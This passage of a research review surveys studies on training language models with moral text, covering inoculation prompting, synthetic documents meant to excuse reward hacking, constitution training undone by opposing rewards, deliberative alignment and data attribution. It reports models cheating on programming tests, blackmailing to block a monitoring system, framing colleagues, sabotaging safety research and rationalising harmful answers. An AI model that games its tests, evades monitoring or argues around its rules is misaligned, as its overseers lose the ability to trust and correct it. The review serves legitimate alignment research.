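Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence is too thin to say that such documents can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI. Their results support caution about relying on documents alone, but are weaker evidence about whether explaining right and wrong would help. They ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that leading developers probably have better methods. The charter documents they print give bureaucratic reasons for the rules, and don't describe anyone drowning or losing a livelihood because a clerk chose wrongly. In one, clerks must apply the rules exactly so that an auditor can repeat the procedure and arrive at the same crew.

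Arguments from harm might last longer, because much pretraining text already supports the idea that hurting people is bad, while nothing on the web supports a preference for low registry ranks. But real moral situations also trigger existing associations that favour the wrong act, such as the value of finishing a task. Documents may fail to override these associations, as happened in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

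The weekly limit would be a good first test. The current charter treats it as a formal condition, but tired crews endanger themselves. One set of documents could state the limit and show clerks applying it. A second set, with the same cases and the same number of tokens, could also show how a ship hit the rocks after a clerk sent its exhausted crew out for a fourth run. The fine-tuning examples would still omit the limit, and a few would favour profit.

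The researchers would first have to check whether a model trained without the added documents sends tired crews. If it already refuses to, training on the documents can't improve its choices. They could then adjust the price of the safe crew until that model chose it about half the time, much as they balanced prices in the original tests.

The most informative dockets would include dangers the rule doesn't account for. In one, a crew with only one run this week might have two feverish sailors, which the charter doesn't mention. In another, the tie-break on registry rank might send a crew into a storm when an equally qualified crew could sail a day later. A model that had learned only the charter would send both crews, while one that had learned why the limit exists would hesitate. A docket could also create a goal conflict by having the owners threaten to replace the clerk if profits fell.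 The score would have to be based on which crews the model sends, since its opinions about the charter hardly changed when its choices did.

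## When reinforcement learning rewards wrongdoing

The contrary examples that undid the shipping charter were answers for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect in the same direction. Developers rarely intend to reward wrongdoing, but their scoring is imperfect. If a programming exercise counts as solved when its tests pass, a model that rigs the result gets the same reward as one that writes a correct solution.

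In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on exercises in this way also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Moral text might stop a model from learning the rewarded act, or stop that act from leading to broader bad conduct. The evidence for the second effect is better, though still mixed.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

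Inoculation prompting is the best-tested remedy for the spread. Developers add an instruction during training and remove it afterwards. Two groups published the method in the same month. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested it on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they instead trained it with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then removed the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

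They argue that training changes a model less when the text is easier to predict. The instruction makes the Spanish predictable, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The model still learns to write in capitals because the instruction doesn't account for them. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had a similar effect on models trained to write insecure code. They still wrote insecure code afterwards, but behaved badly elsewhere much less often.

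Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed the one visible test but failed others, and added a request for such programs to each prompt. When tested without the request, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions helped much less. Wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction far less effective.

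An inoculation prompt explains the bad act by something other than the model's character. Tan and colleagues also tested whether such an explanation could rely on earlier training. They first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named Spanish outright, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. Earlier learning can therefore change what a model learns from later examples, though not reliably.

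According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the bad behaviour can persist in some contexts after such training, even when ordinary tests no longer find it.

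### Documents that excuse cheating

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to control the training run and add the prompt. Jose and Stastny wanted the protection to last through training that the developer doesn't control, so they put the excuse into documents. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta had already post-trained, on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

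One of the documents is an imagined magazine article from 2035. It describes a boat-racing AI that circled for bonus points instead of finishing the race, and hospitals that met a waiting-time target by redefining "waiting". In the article, laboratories came to value AIs that find such loopholes, because developers could then fix the loopholes. The article also includes an invented evaluation in which this approach led to 61% fewer safety incidents. The document is loosely about consequences, since it justifies the AIs' conduct by its results.

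The reinforcement learning used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model's instructions mentioned ways to cheat. Jose and Stastny scored misconduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations led by an automated auditor, and two came from fictional workplaces in which the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it, or frame a colleague to gain influence.

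The documents made the outcome worse. Models trained on them before learning to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without them. The models trained on the documents did worse on all ten measures. With an inoculation prompt, the original model still learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

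Some of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. In the blackmail scenario, misconduct rose from almost nothing to about 90% as soon as the model had read the documents. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and they note that critics consider such scenarios unrealistic. Diluting the documents with far more ordinary text didn't help. Leaving that scenario out gives a clearer view of what the rewards did:

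| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Cheating increased misconduct about four times as much in the model trained on the documents. That model also learned to cheat sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of model ended up cheating nearly every time, and misconduct stopped rising once they did.

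Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break. This is easy to believe because the printed article has to keep mentioning the two together to argue that exploiting loopholes is not a sign of misalignment, and *Negation Neglect* reported that models can fail to learn a negation.

The article's excuse may also not fit what the model did. The article praises AIs that find a loophole and tell their developers about it. In training, the model used the loophole and got its reward without having to report anything. If it had absorbed the article's standard, it would have had reason to think it was violating that standard. One of the inoculation prompts, by contrast, asked for reward hacking and called it "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats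 might have worked better.

### A belief that withstood argument

The documents seemed to have worked before the reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny checked this with tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, who proposed three signs that an implanted claim counts as a belief: the model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it under pressure, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

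In one case, the model learned the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that heat. Models generally applied plausible false claims in such tasks. They also held to the claims through four rounds of debate with another model, and a reasoning model still held to them when given more time to think.

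By contrast, a model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Classifiers trained on a model's activations could also distinguish all but the most plausible implanted falsehoods from true statements.

Jose and Stastny's model showed the first two signs. It expressed the belief more often than the original Llama did, both when asked directly and in related tasks. It still did so when told that its training had contained something false, or when another model argued against it. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favourably. Jose and Stastny did not examine its activations, so the third sign is untested.

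A developer relying on these tests would have expected the documents to protect the model. In the shipping world, interviews missed a change that had already happened in a model's choices, whereas here they failed to predict what the model would learn next. This second failure is harder to check for because the developer would have to run the later training.

Part of the explanation may be that the tests measured the wrong kind of belief. Slocum and colleagues studied beliefs about isolated facts and warn that beliefs about what ought to be done may behave differently. Several of the questions Jose and Stastny print are also factual, such as whether a standards body has published rules for finding flaws in AI systems. A model could learn from the documents that respected institutions approve of looking for loopholes and still associate cheating with bad character.

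### Creating an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could influence reinforcement learning at all by teaching the model an association it didn't already have. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) in which AIs that exploit loopholes also tend to be consequentialists, meaning that they judge acts by their outcomes. One document is a museum label that cites an invented study of 137 models. They trained a fresh copy of Llama on these documents and then rewarded it for cheating.

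This time the documents had the intended effect. After learning to cheat, the model trained on them gave outcome-based reasons in ethical dilemmas much more often. The original Llama showed no meaningful change after the same reinforcement learning, and training on the documents alone did not produce a comparable shift. As the model learned to cheat, it also took on the trait that the documents linked to cheating, much as in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment.

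Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Pretraining had presumably linked cheating to bad character over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and 200 million more were not enough to undo that. They admit that the distinction is a simplification, because the documents excusing cheating also created a new association, between cheating and helpfulness, which failed to displace the existing one. The two sets of documents also differed in other ways, and the evidence comes from one model and one set of exercises. They trained only a small set of added weights, and training the whole model might change more.

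If they are right, the failure is stronger evidence against training on text that tries to make a suspect act seem respectable than against training on text that explains why harm is wrong. The second kind would usually reinforce an association the model already has. But if later training rewarded the harmful act, that association would still have to compete with a new one.

In the museum label from the successful experiment, the AI that reasons about outcomes is the one that misleads customers, and it defends itself by saying that its developers measured only satisfaction. A model can learn from such text to associate weighing outcomes with cheating, so moral training text would need to show people and AIs acting well because they considered the consequences. The benchmark measured only the reasons a model gave, so it doesn't show whether becoming more consequentialist changed the model's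 conduct.

### A special mode for bad behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues got a more favourable result by creating an association that did not compete with any other. Their documents describe a mode, marked by a newly invented token, in which an AI may misbehave for safety research, while it behaves well everywhere else. In one document, an AI in this mode plays down the symptoms of a possible heart attack, and a researcher's note explains that it would normally direct the user to emergency care. The documents still present the advice as harmful.

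The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. They then trained it on general conversations, and after that fine-tuned it on reckless medical, financial and sports advice, with a prompt stating that the model was in the special mode. They tested the resulting model without the token. The comparison model was fine-tuned with the same prompts but was not trained on the documents, so it had not learned any special meaning for the token's name.

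| Test | Misconduct without documents | Misconduct with documents |
|---|---|---|
| New questions asking for advice | 49% | 21% |
| Six broader tests | 41% | 17% |

Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to other settings. Documents about rogue AIs or malicious users also helped, although they did not focus on reckless advice. Even documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking lowered the rates somewhat. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having a separate mode, whatever the documents taught about wrongdoing.

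O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice directly. Without protection, misconduct rose almost to its maximum. A set of documents covering all three kinds of bad behaviour kept misconduct near zero outside the special mode in every run. Inoculation prompting and every narrower set of documents each failed in at least one run. But inoculation prompting did better when the reward also covered following detailed formatting instructions. In the fine-tuning experiment, it worked better than the documents against reckless advice and about as well on the broader tests.

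The method's results depended heavily on its configuration. When the researchers raised the amount of document text from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens, the rate of reckless advice rose from 26% to 38%. They suspect that the many examples of misconduct began to outweigh the statement restricting it to the special mode. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model. Misconduct also partly returned when a prompt resembled the training prompts but did not contain the token. O'Brien and colleagues consider the method a proof of concept that developers should not yet rely on.

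The method also depends more on the developer than Jose and Stastny's documents were meant to. The developer has to know which stage of training contains the bad examples and mark it with the token, which they can't do if they haven't noticed that a reward is flawed. Every test was a single exchange, so the results don't cover long tasks with tools.

### Rewards that contradict a constitution

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger rewarded a model for breaking rules it was supposed to follow. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, and a constitution with five rules. Three concern harm, honesty and cheating on evaluations. The other two are a preference for certain cheeses and a preference for America. These were included because the original model lacks them, which makes it easy to see whether the training worked.

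The researchers trained the models on the constitution using synthetic documents, then example conversations, then reinforcement learning in which another model scored answers against the rules. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and gave fewer harmful answers. On the agentic misalignment tests, however, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Training on the constitution had not improved the models' behaviour in a goal conflict, even before they were rewarded for violating it.

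The researchers then ran two kinds of opposing training, one rewarding answers to harmful requests in certain circumstances and the other rewarding cheating on programming tasks. The models learned both behaviours. They were slower than the original model to start giving harmful answers, but reached about the same rate by the end. A version trained without the rule against harm showed a similar delay, so that rule was not the cause. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts further slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not prevent it, and did not reduce cheating.

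The models still referred to their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they wrote reasoning that the rules did not cover the request. The figure for the original model after the same rewards was 34%. In one case the model described a makeshift blade as "just a small weapon". In another it allowed a request about card fraud on the grounds that the crime was not lethal. Li and colleagues had found that explaining rules made models much less likely to twist them, but their experiment did not reward models for doing so.

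The earlier training kept more of its effect on behaviour that reinforcement learning did not reward. On written tasks unlike the programming exercises, the models still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, their lying also increased less than the original model's. This is consistent with how Claude's constitution training persisted through reinforcement learning when the rewards, like the training documents, favoured harmless conduct.

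None of these studies found documents that stopped a model from learning the rewarded behaviour. Jose and Stastny's models cheated with or without the documents, and the models trained on a constitution also cheated. The documents had more effect on what else the models learned from the rewarded behaviour, and in Jose and Stastny's study that effect was harmful.

### American interests as a reason to avoid harm

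*It's Just a Small Weapon* uses three versions of the constitution. The first gives no reason for the rules, and the second gives only the formal reason that the constitution assigns them. The third appeals to loyalty to America. It tells the model not to help anyone cause serious harm, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems.

The models did learn these reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the second version cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. Yet all three were about equally harmful after training with the opposing rewards, and they argued their way around the rule against harm about as often and in much the same way. Adding a motive to a rule evidently isn't enough to protect it, though with one training run per version, the experiment could have missed smaller differences.

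Concern for the victim might do better than the American reason, which considers only one consequence, damage to a country's reputation. If a model privately helps one person commit fraud and nobody finds out, that damage may never occur, so the model could take the reason seriously and still help. A reason based on harm to others would apply whether or not anyone found out. Under such a reason, the model that excused card fraud as non-lethal would have had to consider the person who lost the money. It might still have learned to excuse that person's loss if doing so earned a reward, and no experiment here tests this.

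Later reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for America, even when the rewards did not oppose the constitution, while the arbitrary preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. The third constitution's rule against harm was therefore based on a value that further training was likely to weaken.

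## Teaching moral reasoning only after pretraining

Changing pretraining is expensive, and most developers who build on someone else's model can't do it at all. If moral training in the last stage carried over to new situations and lasted through further training, training on text about consequences earlier would add little. Post-training experiments also take little enough compute that researchers can vary the reward or the kind of moral reasoning, which few of the document experiments did.

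### Reasoning over written rules

In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that several later studies have adapted. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two causes of earlier safety failures. Models had to answer at once, without time to think through a borderline request. They also had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples, because developers used the written rules to produce the labels but never showed them to the model. The new method has five steps:

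1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety prompt, the developer puts the relevant rules into the model's instructions. The model reasons in writing about those rules and then answers.
3. A scoring model that can read the rules filters out the poor results.
4. The developer deletes the rules from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so it has to learn both the rules and how to reason about them.
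5. In reinforcement learning, the same scoring model rewards new attempts.

In OpenAI's example of deliberative alignment, a user sends an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for an adult website. The model o1 decodes the request, identifies the trick, cites a rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. The printed reasoning uses the rule to justify the refusal, but includes no justification for the rule and no discussion of whom the act might harm. Deliberative alignment therefore began by training models to apply rules, with little about consequences.

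OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 also reasoned before answering, which the other models did not do by default, so this comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

Later results with the method are mixed. Li and colleagues used its first stage as their baseline, and it reduced misconduct less than training on documents and then on conversations. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) used the method to train models not to scheme (secretly pursue their own goals), and further reinforcement learning on general skills weakened the effect only slightly.

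The effect was much less durable when the rewards opposed the rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger had produced their example conversations with a similar prompt, which asked the model to consider its constitution as it reasoned. After rewarding harmful answers, they tried putting the constitution back into the instructions and, separately, starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. Forgetting the rules was therefore not the main problem, and a model trained to reason about rules can also learn to justify breaking them.

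### Unsafe answers that resemble the earlier model

Even without opposing rewards, this kind of training can leave a model unreliable. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six student models on safety reasoning written by seven other reasoning models, the teachers. The students had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and some were larger than their teachers. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student. Training on a weak teacher's reasoning also reduced general ability, and the 14-billion-parameter student lost 48 to 57% of its general test performance when its teacher had 1.5 billion parameters.

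The researchers then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single attempt had failed, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The students had learned to refuse but did so inconsistently.

To find out what distinguished the unsafe answers, the researchers passed each answer through the student as it was before and after the safety training. They compared the two versions' activations at the last token, *h*₀ and *h*₁:

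similarity = (*h*₀ · *h*₁) / (|*h*₀| |*h*₁|)

A similarity near 1 means the safety training barely changed how the model represents that answer. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity. Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity out of eight reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three test sets, and by 22 to 48% when the students had also had reinforcement learning. Choosing at random made almost no difference. After the first stage, choosing by similarity also lowered scores in mathematics by about 8% and in general knowledge by about 11%.

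Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the base model. But their "base" models were assistants that developers had already post-trained, so the result doesn't show that pretraining is responsible. High similarity may also mean only that the safety training had little effect on those answers. Still, the result suggests that moral text earlier in training could help. If a model sometimes reverts to its earlier behaviour, improving that behaviour would make the lapses less harmful.

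### Training on one ethical framework at a time

Deliberative alignment teaches models a developer's rules. In *MoralReason*, An and Du instead trained models to follow ethical theories, including one in which an act's outcomes determine whether it is right, so *MoralReason* comes closest among post-training studies to testing reasoning about consequences.

They used 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. For every dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned separately under three frameworks and chose an action for each:

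- Utilitarian reasoning asks which outcomes to produce, and aims at the most good.
- Duty-based reasoning asks what one is obliged to do and what one must never do.
- Virtue-based reasoning asks what an act shows about one's character.

In one dilemma, an enemy soldier is wounded and can't fight now but soon will. Killing him is right under utilitarianism but wrong under the other two frameworks. In another, an armed abuser ignores police commands and threatens to kill a victim, and shooting the abuser is right under all three frameworks.

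The researchers taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter base model, to reason before answering. They then trained a separate copy for each framework by reinforcement learning, using 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed. The model made four attempts at a time. An attempt earned 3 points for the framework's preferred action, lost 1 for the other action and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word typical of the framework, up to 2 points. These bonus points couldn't make a wrong choice outscore a right one, but they gave the model an incentive to use the framework's vocabulary.

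The test consisted of 50 new dilemmas, with no mention of any framework in the prompt. For each framework *f*, the researchers first calculated *s*(*f*), the average probability that the model chose the action *f* favours. They then turned the three results into shares that add up to 1:

score(*f*) = exp(*s*(*f*)/τ) / Σ exp(*s*(*g*)/τ), summed over all three frameworks *g*

| Training | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Virtue-based score |
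|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Duty-based | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Virtue-based | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the duty-based score by 0.450, but these scores are not percentages of correct answers. They come from a formula in which the parameter τ controls how strongly differences are magnified, and the published scores are only possible if τ is below about 0.24. If τ were 0.1, a model that chose the utilitarian action 70% of the time and each rival's action 50% of the time would score 0.79. The model's choices could therefore have changed much less than its scores.

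Consequence-based reasoning seems to have been the easiest for the model to learn. The utilitarian score kept improving throughout the 150 training steps, while the duty-based score peaked at step 75 and then fell. An and Du report the best score reached during training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves. This favours the duty-based model most, because its score later fell.

The comparison between frameworks is not quite fair. There are only two actions to choose from, so at least two of the three frameworks always favour the same one. A framework that often agrees with another can't reach as high a score, even if the model follows it perfectly. The virtue score started at 0.586, which left plenty of room for improvement, but it fell during training. This counts against An and Du's suggestion that virtue training failed because the model already leaned towards virtue.

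The new dilemmas came from the same collection and had the same format, so they were only slightly out-of-distribution. The experiment also measures agreement with a theory, so a model can get a high utilitarian score by recommending that someone kill a wounded man. The experiment shows that a small amount of post-training can teach a model to make choices that fit a consequence-based theory, but it doesn't show that the model behaves better or avoids unethical actions that would advance its own goal.

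### Moral training under attack

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested whether moral training holds up when someone tries to override it. Singh trained models on a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The simplest reward was the game's payoff. A second version added a moral judgement of each action. A third instead added another language model's score for the quality of the moral reasoning, including whether it was consistent with duty-based ethics and supported the chosen action.

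The tests were quite different from the game. For each of 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing, the model picked one of four actions. Singh had rated each action for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness, with lower scores for more ethical choices. The model was given the stories with and without adversarial instructions to adopt a different role or outlook. It also answered 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements.

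| Training of the 27-billion-parameter model | Score without attack | Average increase under attack | Accuracy on ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.162 | 78.0% |
| Game payoff only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 77.5% |
| Payoff and moral judgement of actions | 0.035 | 0.032 | 66.5% |
| Payoff and score for moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 | 66.5% |

Moral training reduced the damage from the attacks by about four-fifths, but accuracy on ETHICS fell by 11.5 points. Singh checked that the answers were still readable, so the fall reflects a change in the model's judgements. Half of the ETHICS questions were about duties, which were also the basis of the third reward. Moral training therefore improved the model's conduct but worsened its judgement, at least as these tests measure them.

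Rewarding reasoning did no better than rewarding actions, which counts against the idea that a model must learn moral reasoning for its good conduct to carry over. However, the content of the reward did matter. A larger test used 205 stories and five random seeds, and its training also included adversarial instructions. In that test, rewarding moral reasoning cut the average increase from 0.175 to 0.030, while random rewards brought no improvement.

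The benefit was less certain in smaller models. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family also improved, but action rewards did slightly better than reasoning rewards. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, none of the differences was clear. Singh suggests that very small models can learn to sound moral without acting morally, because the scoring model gives nearly all their reasoning the same score. Nobody had checked the scoring model against human moral judgements.

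One attack, which asked the model to play a fictional character, still raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 0.032 to 0.125. Singh also found that steering the model along a single direction in its activations reproduced 83% of the average protection. Much of the training may therefore have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

### From health advice to cheating on code

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* whether good conduct can generalise as widely as bad conduct does in emergent misalignment. They listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test these traits in twelve domains. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

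In one conversation, someone wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brightened within 50 minutes, which requires new firmware. A good answer suggests looking for a way to avoid the update or trying it on a few robots first, defines when to stop, and states the remaining risk. Such an answer shows "downside aware planning", a trait close to reasoning about consequences. Across released models, scores on this trait had a rank correlation of 0.91 with scores on a deception benchmark. That doesn't show that one causes the other, and the researchers did not train a model on this trait alone.

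Two models started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power. The baseline trained entirely on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other model, the new conversations replaced 5% of that data. This model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

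Another version was trained only on conversations about health, as a stricter test of transfer. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health and did significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that were impossible without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests.

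The new conversations might have helped simply by making ethical problems more familiar, as OpenAI suggested for its documents about AIs. To check, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. The model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. The other model did not improve significantly on any of them, so familiarity with the topic was not enough here.

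Health advice and programming are very different subjects, so this is better evidence of distant transfer than most of the document experiments provide. It doesn't show that explanations are necessary, because the criteria reward what an answer does. Some answers do give reasons, such as one that warns a user who plans to stop taking a sedative that sudden withdrawal can cause seizures. The tests included the agentic misalignment scenarios, but the overall averages don't show how much the training helped with goal conflicts.

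Good conduct learned in conversation doesn't always carry over to programming. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarding good conduct in conversations did not reduce cheating on code, even though some of the conversations were about gaming a metric. But the programming rewards in that study favoured cheating, whereas OpenAI's standard data was not designed to do so.

### Resistance to later harmful training

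Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training, first by putting harmful instructions before the test conversations. Instructions to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be careful and helpful improved both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions.

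Next, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

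The trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, documents about well-behaved AIs did not consistently protect against emergent misalignment.

The cause of the protection is uncertain, however. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes the comparison model as matched for computing power, but for this test Jagadeesh and colleagues used a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning on the baseline from their main experiment would settle this.

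Khursheed, Sosis and Roger's *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examines models trained never to refuse. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon*, such training can cause emergent misalignment and an incoherent character, and training a model on a constitution reduces both. That summary doesn't separate the effect of documents from the effect of conversations. The newer study gives results for each stage. Lying on factual questions fell after training on the documents and example conversations, but returned almost to its original rate after reinforcement learning on the constitution.

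### Which values bring others with them

Training on health advice happened to improve honesty in programming, but a developer would like to know in advance what training will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of four base models, each copy on one of 66 values in Anthropic's constitution. They used preference training or supervised fine-tuning, then measured how training on each value affected the others in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict.

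Suppose a model's average score for honesty is *a* before it trains on, say, fairness, and *a*′ afterwards. The effect on honesty is:

- (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises or stays the same
- (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods reached 0.45, where the maximum possible was about 0.89. One of these methods takes the model's average activations on responses that support a value, subtracts the average on responses that oppose it, and compares the resulting directions for different values.

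A correlation of 0.45 still leaves much of the variation unexplained. But the contrast with 0.05 suggests that choosing moral text by its wording is risky, because two values that sound alike to a reader may have little effect on each other in a model. Training a model on a good value can also have harmful side effects. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

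The relations between values were similar across models from two different developers, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. The most natural explanation is that the models learned these relations from similar pretraining text, although the study did not test this. If so, pretraining partly determines which other values a lesson in post-training will affect. That fits Jose and Stastny's experiments, in which documents could create a new association but not override an established one.

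### What earlier moral text could still add

Post-training can evidently produce broad improvements without any special moral documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues found such improvements in their health-only model, and Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in Claude with a small set of advice about dilemmas. Developers can therefore no longer justify moral text in pretraining simply by arguing that later training teaches only narrow habits.

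The best remaining argument for pretraining on text that traces consequences is that it could change what post-training builds on. Every model in these studies had already been trained on a vast amount of text about harm, honesty and medicine. Rewarding honest health advice may also make a model more honest about programming because pretraining had already connected the two kinds of honesty. Text that traces consequences could strengthen such connections or create missing ones, for example between leaking a file and the effect on the person whose details it contains. Researchers could test this by pretraining only one of two models on such text, giving both the same rewards for honest health advice, and comparing how much their honesty improves in other areas.

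No study here compares moral text in pretraining with moral training afterwards while matching both data and computing power. Jagadeesh and colleagues matched computing power, but their two models differed only in reinforcement learning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used far more document tokens than question-and-answer tokens. Kutasov and colleagues matched the content of documents and chat, but did not compare their effects on behaviour.

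Token counts alone are not enough to match pretraining with later training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at each prompt and another model may score them, so a small set of prompts can use more computing power than a large set of documents. A fair study would have to report two comparisons, one with the same moral content and one with the same total compute. It would also need a strong post-training baseline, because outperforming a model trained on a few thousand plain refusals is little evidence that adding moral reasoning to pretraining is worthwhile for a developer who can already reward good conduct across twelve domains.

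## Tracing ethical behaviour back to training data

The experiments so far train a few models on different text and compare them. Researchers using data attribution instead start with something a finished model does and estimate which training documents made it more likely. If this worked well, a developer could find out whether stories about consequences, statements of principle or something else contributed to a model's refusal to blackmail Kyle.

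### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics. An influence function estimates how much a model's loss on a test answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability.

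Call the document *z* and the test answer *q*. The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss on a text changes as each parameter changes. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, or how steeply the loss on all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. To first order, increasing the weight of *z* by a small amount ε changes the loss on *q* by

−ε ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

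Suppose a model has only two parameters, with *H* = diag(2, 4) and ∇*L*(*q*) = (1, 2).

1. One document has the gradient (2, 4). Dividing each entry by the matching curvature gives (1, 1). Training lowers the loss on the document, so extra weight pushes the parameters the other way, by (−1, −1) for each unit of ε.
2. Combining that push with the gradient of the answer gives (1 × −1) + (2 × −1) = −3. The loss on the answer falls, so the document helps.
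3. Another document has the gradient (2, −4) and pushes the parameters by (−1, 1). The result is (1 × −1) + (2 × 1) = +1, so this document makes the answer less likely.

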